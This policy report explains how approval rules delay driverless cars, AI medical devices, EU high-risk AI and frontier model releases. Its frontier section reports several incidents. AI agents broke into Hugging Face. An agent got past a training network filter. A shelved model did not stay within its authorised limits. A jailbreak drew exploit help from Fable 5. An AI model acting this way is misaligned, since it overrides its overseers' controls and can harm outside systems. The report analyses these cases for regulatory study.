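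Tests that combine simulation with a track can at least identify a bad system quickly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving program, in simulation and at a University of Michigan track. It had only 6 of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed dangerous situations the researchers had not known about. A program this poor fails within a few hundred miles, but telling a good program from a slightly better one requires extremely realistic simulated traffic.

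### Permits, vehicle rules and money

No US agency examines how well a car's software drives before the car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates problems afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the federal agency opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin.

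The federal standards have caused more trouble for cars with unusual designs, because many of the standards were written for cars with a human driver, a steering wheel and pedals. A manufacturer that leaves out these controls needs an exemption, which has traditionally covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year. General Motors applied for an exemption in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle for its robotaxi company Cruise, but had not received one when it abandoned the vehicle in 2024. Waymo avoided the problem by fitting its equipment to cars with ordinary controls.

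US states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and received permission in August 2023, so this last step took about eight months.

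Cruise received the same permission on the same day. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. General Motors, which had spent about $10 billion on Cruise, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. It cited the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was probably not the only reason.

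An earlier accident had a similar effect on Uber. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber stopped testing for nine months and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

Freedom Bunker reports that rules adopted in April 2026 let California's DMV restrict only part of a company's operations, which is why Waymo lost access to freeways but kept its service on city streets.

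Few companies could have paid for such a long wait. Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026) reports that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, had an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. At half a million rides a week, the 2026 loss is about $315 a ride, although it also includes other businesses and the cost of expansion. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Losses this large can slow expansion even where a company has every permit.

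### Strict and permissive states

Driverless taxis took years to reach the public even in states that required almost no permits, which suggests that permits did not cause most of the delay. Arizona's governor opened the state's roads to self-driving tests in 2015 with few conditions. Waymo needed five more years to open a driverless service to the public there, and it chose suburbs with wide streets and little rain. Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars in 2017 and required no special permit, but no company carried the public there without drivers until Cruise began in Austin in late 2022.

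Waymo began offering paid driverless rides in San Francisco about three years after it did in Phoenix. California's rules probably caused at most that much delay, because the city's hills, crowds and double-parked cars also made driving harder. Waymo did not begin driverless tests there, even with its own employees as passengers, until 2022.

California has some of the most demanding rules, yet it also has most of Waymo's service, with 357,000 weekly rides in September, or perhaps 70 per cent of the company's national total. However, companies choose cities partly for their wealth and density, and Waymo might have grown faster in California if it had needed fewer permits. Where the technology already works, approval can add very little time. Nevada approved Waymo's paid service in August 2026, and according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, the company began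 carrying the public there on 14 September.

The comparison includes only places that eventually allowed driverless taxis. When Waymo began testing in New York City in 2025, state law required a person at the wheel, and only new legislation could change that, whatever the evidence from Phoenix. Regulation therefore explains little of the wait for the first driverless taxis, but much more of why some large cities still had none after the technology worked elsewhere.

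## Approval of AI in medical devices and other regulated products

AI already has to wait for approval when it is part of a kind of product that governments regulated before AI arrived. Software that looks for strokes on brain scans, for example, is a medical device under US law, so its maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA typically takes four to five months to review such software. Testing the software takes less time than testing a drug, because makers can usually use existing scans.

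### The FDA's routes for devices

*510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the law, is the usual route for devices. The company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. If a device has low to moderate risk but no predicate, the company can ask for *De Novo* classification, which creates a new category. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that later devices can use the new one as their predicate. High-risk devices need *premarket approval*, which often requires clinical trials.

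The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. He counts 6 authorisations in 2015 and 335 in 2025. Laurent's *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) gives the same total but notes that the FDA does not consider the list complete.

The table combines Mesko's counts with review times from two studies. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* covers 952 devices authorised between 1995 and 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024. It measures the time from submission to clearance, including any time companies spent answering the FDA's questions.

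| Route | AI devices, September 2026 | Median review, 1995–2024 | Median review, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 134 days | 151 days |
| De Novo | 40 | 264 days | 372 days |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 349 days | Not given |

In 2024, devices that were the first of their kind waited about seven months longer for authorization than devices with a predicate, an earlier device they could be compared with. Few companies face this longer wait, because almost 40 devices are cleared for every one authorized through De Novo, the route for new kinds of device. The drawback of relying on predicates is that small differences can add up, so the last device in a long chain may differ a great deal from the first even if each closely resembles the one before it.

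These figures leave out the work companies do before they apply. The heart-attack detector Queen of Hearts shows how long the whole process can take. Its maker, Powerful Medical (2026), says the software detected over 120,000 heart attacks in Europe in 2025. The FDA gave it "breakthrough" status, which offers closer contact with reviewers, in March 2025, but the company did not announce De Novo authorisation until 18 months later, in September 2026.

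### Tests on old scans

Few AI devices have gone through the kind of trial that a new drug needs. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared by 2023. Only 305 had a reported method of data collection. For 252 of these, all the data were retrospective, from past patients, while the other 53 had at least some data collected prospectively. Only six devices had a reported randomised trial, though some makers may have run trials without reporting them.

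A drug trial needs new patients, but a company can test software that detects strokes on scans taken five years ago, because doctors already know which of those patients had one. The company can finish the test in days if a hospital has kept the scans and will share them. The test also needs fewer cases, because it measures how often the software is right, whereas a drug trial has to detect a small difference between two groups of patients.

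Such tests can still be imprecise. Among the 323 devices with a reported sample size, the median was 300. Suppose 60 of 300 scans show a stroke and the software finds 54 of them. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it detects, is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 95 per cent.

A test on old scans also cannot show whether patients do better. Suppose the software detects 90 per cent of strokes (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 90 per cent of people who have not had one (its *specificity*). If a hospital scans 1,000 people and ten have had a stroke, the software will find about nine of the strokes and raise about 99 false alarms. Doctors may start to ignore it, and only a study in a working hospital would reveal this. Both measures were reported for only 49 of the 168 devices from 2024.

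### Updating a model after approval

A company normally needs a new clearance to make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits hip implants better than software. If every retrained model needed a 134-day review, and each update built on the one before, the company could release only two or three updates a year.

A *predetermined change control plan* lets a company avoid most of this waiting. The company describes in its original application the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks they could bring. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. For example, a company might plan to retrain its stroke detector for new brands of scanner and test each version on 500 fresh scans. If sensitivity stayed above 90 per cent, it could release that version without another application. A version that also detected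 tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

The FDA authorised the first predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2020, years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has been studying similar plans. Its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* gives frequent updates as a reason AI devices are harder to oversee after they go on sale.

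### Generative AI devices

None of the devices on the FDA's list uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, although ChatGPT has been available since November 2022. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has given breakthrough status to a few such tools, including two that draft radiology reports. The agency has also let some companies try generative devices in a pilot programme without prior authorisation. Most companies, however, are building administrative tools that fall outside device law. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, said that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Approval rules have probably delayed products that were never submitted for review, and measures of review time do not include that delay. Another plausible reason for caution is that these models tend to invent facts.

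In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The main difficulty is that users can type anything and may get a different answer each time, so nobody can test every case. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering a method modelled on how hospitals assess doctors. A company would first test the device on benchmarks of medical knowledge, communication and safe behaviour, then confirm the results with real cases. For some devices, old patient records might be enough. Others might run in "shadow" mode, working on live hospital cases without affecting care. The riskiest might need a prospective study.

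Risk would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A program that gives a doctor a risk score would face lighter requirements than one that tells a patient whether to go to hospital.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Accelerated approval of drugs makes a similar trade, which went wrong when confirmatory trials were late or failed. Generative devices add a further problem because the product may change while it is being monitored. Many companies will build on another firm's general model, which that firm may update without asking them. The FDA is asking how device makers should detect such updates. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information, which device makers could then cite in their applications.

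The paper has no legal force, and the FDA says it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the paper drew hundreds of comments. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, because the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance only years later. The final guidance on change control plans for AI came in December 2024. At the same pace, guidance on generative devices would arrive in about 2032, but the FDA could authorise individual products well before then, as it authorised the first change control plans before finalising its guidance on them.

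Congress could also change the rules. ExecutiveGov (2026) describes a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, from Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee. It would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, so that improved versions could reach patients sooner, and divide oversight of health AI between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. The bill's prospects are uncertain, since Cassidy is leaving the chairmanship and Democrats will control the Senate in the new Congress (Holland & Knight, 2026).

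### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further by applying product rules to some AI that no product law covered. Its AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for *high-risk* systems. Before selling such a system, its maker must complete a *conformity assessment*, a procedure to show that a product meets legal requirements. To sell software that ranks job applicants, a company goes through six steps.

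1. The company decides whether its system is high-risk. The Act lists uses that generally are, including hiring, marking exams and judging whether people can repay a loan. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside assessment, or if it is such a product itself. Cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own approval rules.
2. It designs the system to meet the Act's requirements. It must manage risks, check its training data for errors and bias, keep automatic logs, let a person oversee the system, and achieve suitable accuracy and security.
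3. It writes technical documentation and sets up a quality management system, a set of procedures for controlling design, testing and changes.
4. It carries out the conformity assessment, checking the system, the documents and the procedures against the law.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. It can then start selling.
6. It monitors the system in use and reports serious incidents. If it substantially modifies the system, it must repeat the assessment. Changes that it planned and documented at the first assessment do not count, much as under the FDA's change control plans.

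The company in this example may carry out the fourth step itself, and so may the makers of most other systems on the list. The main exception is biometric software, such as face recognition. Its maker may assess the software itself only if it has fully applied official standards. Otherwise it needs a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national government has authorised to check products. AI in a regulated product follows that product's existing procedure. Most diagnostic software needs a notified body under the EU's medical device regulation, so it will need one for the AI requirements too.

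For most high-risk software, the Act adds work but does not require companies to wait for an official's decision. A well-organised company could do much of that work during development.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not give a number or say how to measure it. The EU planned to supply these details through *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows the standards, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standards cover. Without them, each company has to work out what the law requires, and a biometrics company cannot assess its own compliance.

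The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. By late October 2025, nine months before most high-risk duties were due to begin, they had only just released a draft on quality management for public comment. In November the Commission proposed a delay, citing the missing standards as a main reason. Some member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act, and large European companies had lobbied for a pause.

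The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for listed uses such as hiring. It postponed the duties for those uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The late standards delayed the rules but not the products, because companies can keep selling hiring software in the meantime. Most systems already on sale when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before then and to avoid large improvements afterwards.

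### The queue for medical device certificates

Products are delayed if a law takes effect before enough people are ready to check them. The EU adopted its medical device regulation in 2017 and began to apply it in May 2021. Makers of many devices already on sale needed new certificates, and the notified bodies that issue them first needed new authorisation.

By October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. Even if they had issued all of those certificates since May 2021, they averaged only about 117 a month. At that pace, the remaining 6,100 or so applications would have taken more than four years. This estimate is pessimistic, since the bodies were hiring staff and some applicants would withdraw. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end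 of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others.

MedTech Europe, the industry's trade group, surveyed manufacturers in 2022 and found that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as under the old rules. That is three to four times the FDA's median for AI devices with a predicate, although the two figures may not count from the same point in the process. The trade group was campaigning for changes to the regulation, but the Commission's figures also show a serious backlog. Notified bodies blamed part of the backlog on incomplete applications.

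A similar queue could form for medical AI in 2028, because notified bodies will need staff who understand both medicine and machine learning. Hiring software that its maker assesses does not have to wait for a notified body. In December 2025, the Commission proposed removing most of the AI Act's direct requirements for medical devices, partly to avoid assessing them twice.

### Software outside these rules

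Most general-purpose software used in offices and laboratories needs no such approval. A company can use a chatbot to write code, summarise contracts or plan a chemistry experiment without asking the FDA, and none of these uses is on the EU's high-risk list. The AI Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The Commission has separate powers over the general-purpose models behind such software, but companies do not need a certificate for each use.

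The rules for an AI product depend more on its intended use than on its technology. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants can take on the maker's duties under the EU's AI Act. In the United States, a hospital can buy a paperwork tool without waiting for the FDA, while a tool that uses the same model to diagnose patients may need clearance. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added generative AI to its glucose sensors in 2024 to offer wellness advice and said this needed no application.

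Medical use of unregulated AI tools has spread quickly. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) cites surveys suggesting that about half of US physicians use OpenEvidence, a free AI tool that supports clinical decisions. In KFF's own poll, 27 per cent of adults had used AI for questions about their physical health. Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's oversight, so patients can ask one about chest pain. A company that wanted to sell a generative AI device for the same purpose might spend years gathering evidence.

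## Testing and government review before frontier AI models are released

The makers of the most capable AI models now usually release them within weeks of first disclosing them, and no US law requires them to wait for approval. Most let outsiders carry out a *pre-deployment evaluation*, a test for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before a model's release. In June 2026, however, the US government's actions took one model offline for 19 days and delayed wide access to another for about 12 days.

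### How long recent models waited

The table counts from the developer's first public disclosure of a model, or from the first known outside test if that came earlier.

| Model | First disclosure or outside test | Limited access | General release | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | February 2023, in Microsoft's Bing | March 2023 | Safety research, outside tests and revisions |
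| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | April 2026 | None | Selected partners used it to find and fix software flaws |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | None | 9 June 2026, but offline from 12 June to 1 July | Export controls and work on a new safeguard |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | Government go-ahead reported on 8 July 2026 | Government review |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Planned for the days after 3 September | Stricter security and work on safeguards |
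| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | None | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | Poor results in internal tests |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts to test it. It spent the seven months before launch on safety research, risk assessment and revisions, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023).

Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws that hackers could exploit. Instead, it gave the model to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. Two months later it released Fable 5 for general use and gave the partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of staff working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before that launch.

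On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's own safety rules. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, confirmed the rating on 1 September, and began the release two days later with a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The 27 days between the first statement and the release are not quite comparable with GPT-4's seven months, because OpenAI revealed when GPT-4's outside tests had begun, while Astra's probably started before the company said anything in public.

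A table of frontier models should include GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, because listing only released models would create survivorship bias. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to withhold it.

### Pauses in training

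Some delays in 2026 came before a model was ready for release. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company afterwards paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

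On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training exercises.

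A pause in training can cause a longer delay than a review of the same length, because a developer can train its next model while officials examine the finished one.

OpenAI has also proposed requiring a *safety case* before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have long had to write them. For a training run, a company might claim that its agents cannot reach the open internet and cite the results of repeated attempts to get out. A reviewer would then look for gaps in the argument. If engineers wrote the case while they prepared the run, it might add little time, but a reviewer who found a serious gap could stop the run until it was fixed.

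### Voluntary testing by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does much of the government's testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Some tests use models with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

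The agreements are voluntary, and Congress has never formally authorised CAISI. A draft bill described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* would authorise it and allow it $100 million a year for three years.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second route. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access to them for up to 30 days. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

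Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", which may happen before the public release. If a developer gave the government 30 days and its partners another 30, the public would wait 60 days. The order's tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model could complete them without being checked for whether it helps people make biological weapons, although CAISI tests for that separately.

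The order gave officials 60 days to design the details. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was finished but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for testing hacking abilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered.

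They also could not tell whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters because Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced testers. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports that the institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as unenforceable in court.

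### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after the executive order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

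The Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item.

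Lawyers disagree about whether these powers reach an AI model that customers use over the internet. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, calls the controls "unprecedented". Software has long been subject to export law, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the law was designed for the transfer of an identifiable item. When a model running on a computer in Virginia answers a user in Paris, the model's files stay in Virginia. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, thinks the government has still not settled what counts as an export.

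On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that all the models it tested could reproduce the one attack. It nevertheless trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. Hoefer also notes a report, based on a single source, that officials were worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos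 as well.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's letter. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners. According to Stratfor, a political risk analysis company, OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but did not want such reviews to become permanent.

Think tanks on both the left and right of US politics concluded that the voluntary programme amounted to licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that if the government punishes companies that do not cooperate, a programme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had made a similar argument on the day GPT-5.6 launched. But an article in Just Security notes that companies often accept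 voluntary regulation out of self-interest, and government approval might well reassure their customers.

The Fable 5 case is more like a regulator withdrawing a drug than approving one. Anthropic had already released the model, and the evidence against it came from another company.

### State, European and Chinese rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own safety laws for frontier models, which rely mainly on disclosure, incident reports and audits instead of approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An auditor can find that a developer has broken its own plan, but the developer can keep releasing models during the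 audit.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, though some high-risk products must first pass an outside assessment.

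Since August 2023, companies have had to register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could influence public opinion. This rule covers most chatbots. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about political content. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

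Chinese compliance firms commonly quote three to six months for registration, although these are not official figures. Baidu announced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 with access by invitation, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months later. Part of that wait was for the rules to take effect, which happened only in August. Registration is not required for research or for a company's internal tools, so it delays public access more than development.

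The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI registration in China became a licensing system that gives the government a veto over what AI products may output. It warns that US federal pre-release checks could develop in the same way.

### Bills before Congress

The American AI Security Act would create the clearest requirement for review before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would work as follows.

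1. The Commerce Department writes regulations that define which models the law covers.
2. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version, the developer gives the NSA access to it, with information about its training, safety tests and planned release.
3. The NSA has 30 days to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that it could extend this once, by another 30 days.
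4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it can release the model.
5. If the government does not finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway.

The last step resembles US drug law before 1962, when the FDA had a fixed time to object to a new drug. Such a deadline protects developers from delays at an understaffed agency but weakens the review when officials are busiest. CAISI took about two years to complete roughly 40 assessments, and a law covering every substantial update from several companies could easily require more assessments than that.

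Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a looser plan in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the standards agency NIST would write safety standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and auditors would check that developers complied. An aide suggested that national security agencies should test whether models help with weapons, while outside groups might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. The plan has no legislative text, and Cantwell has not decided how to enforce it.

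Separately, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, has said he is preparing an AI bill, and his fellow Republican Ted Cruz wants a role for "independent judges" of AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several other proposals, including Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act, under which NIST would lead a process to test and verify models.

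The FRONTIER Act would mostly apply after a model is released. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that developers would have to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", including one used only inside the company. The power over internal models matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

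| Proposal | Who checks | When | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Before release or after a substantial change | Unmet recommendations, if the NSA finishes on time |
| Cantwell's plan | Government and outside testers, then auditors | Continuously | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | During development and use | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
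| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Before advanced development resumes | A pause until the agency exists, and a ban on releasing superintelligence |

In June, Anthropic also asked for mandatory rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, with a transparent process for government involvement in releases. It promised that in the meantime it would give the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas important to national security.

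None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and those that fail will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto if everyone voted, they would need 11 senators and 31 representatives from outside their party. The roundup also cites a report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

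### Thirty days for a drug and for a model

A 30-day review is about a tenth as long as a ten-month drug review. The FDA also has 30 days to object before a company first tests a drug in people. The NSA could test a finished model immediately, while the FDA's reviewers depend on trials that took years.

A 30-day or 60-day review is long relative to the time a frontier AI model stays ahead of its competitors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the median model stays at the top of its capability index for about seven weeks. A 30-day review would last 61 per cent of that time, and a 60-day review 122 per cent. By comparison, a new drug sells in the US for roughly 13 years before generic copies arrive. A ten-month drug review is about 6 per cent of that period, and the same share of seven weeks would be about three days.

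This comparison exaggerates the loss, however, because a model can stay useful long after another overtakes it. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in ChatGPT for more than two years, and 30 days is only about 4 per cent of that. If every leading developer had to wait 30 days, each model would still lead for about seven weeks, starting a month later. A company would lose its lead only to rivals that did not have to wait, such as Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download.

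A review of fixed length would not necessarily slow the pace of releases. If a company finishes a new model every 60 days and each spends 30 days in review, the public gets each model 30 days later but still gets a new one every 60 days. The pace would slow if models had to wait in a queue for review, or if the company needed public feedback on one model before it could build the next.

### Arguments for and against an FDA for AI

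Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Supporters of this agency argue that a developer gains most of the profit from an early release, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Competition also pushes developers to release quickly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily, but another company with the same test results might not have.

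Gottheimer adds that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The events of June also let supporters argue that, if officials can already take a model offline by letter, a law with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would restrain officials as well as companies. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, subject to disclosure and court review.

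Opponents reply that a formal approval requirement would give officials more power, which they could misuse. The James Madison Institute argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including over the content of a model's output. Courts might also treat some restrictions on models as restrictions on speech. Stratfor warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

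Drug approval is also a poor fit for a general-purpose product. The FDA approves a drug for a specific disease and dose, and weighs its benefits against its harms. An AI model has thousands of uses, too many to run a trial of each. An approval body would probably have to ignore most of them and look for a few severe dangers, as it would under the American AI Security Act. It would then judge safety but not efficacy, much as the FDA did before 1962, and would need no equivalent of a Phase III trial.

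### Whether tests could support the decision

The FDA can refuse a drug because a well-run trial failed to show a benefit. An AI regulator would need equally convincing tests. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of existing tests.

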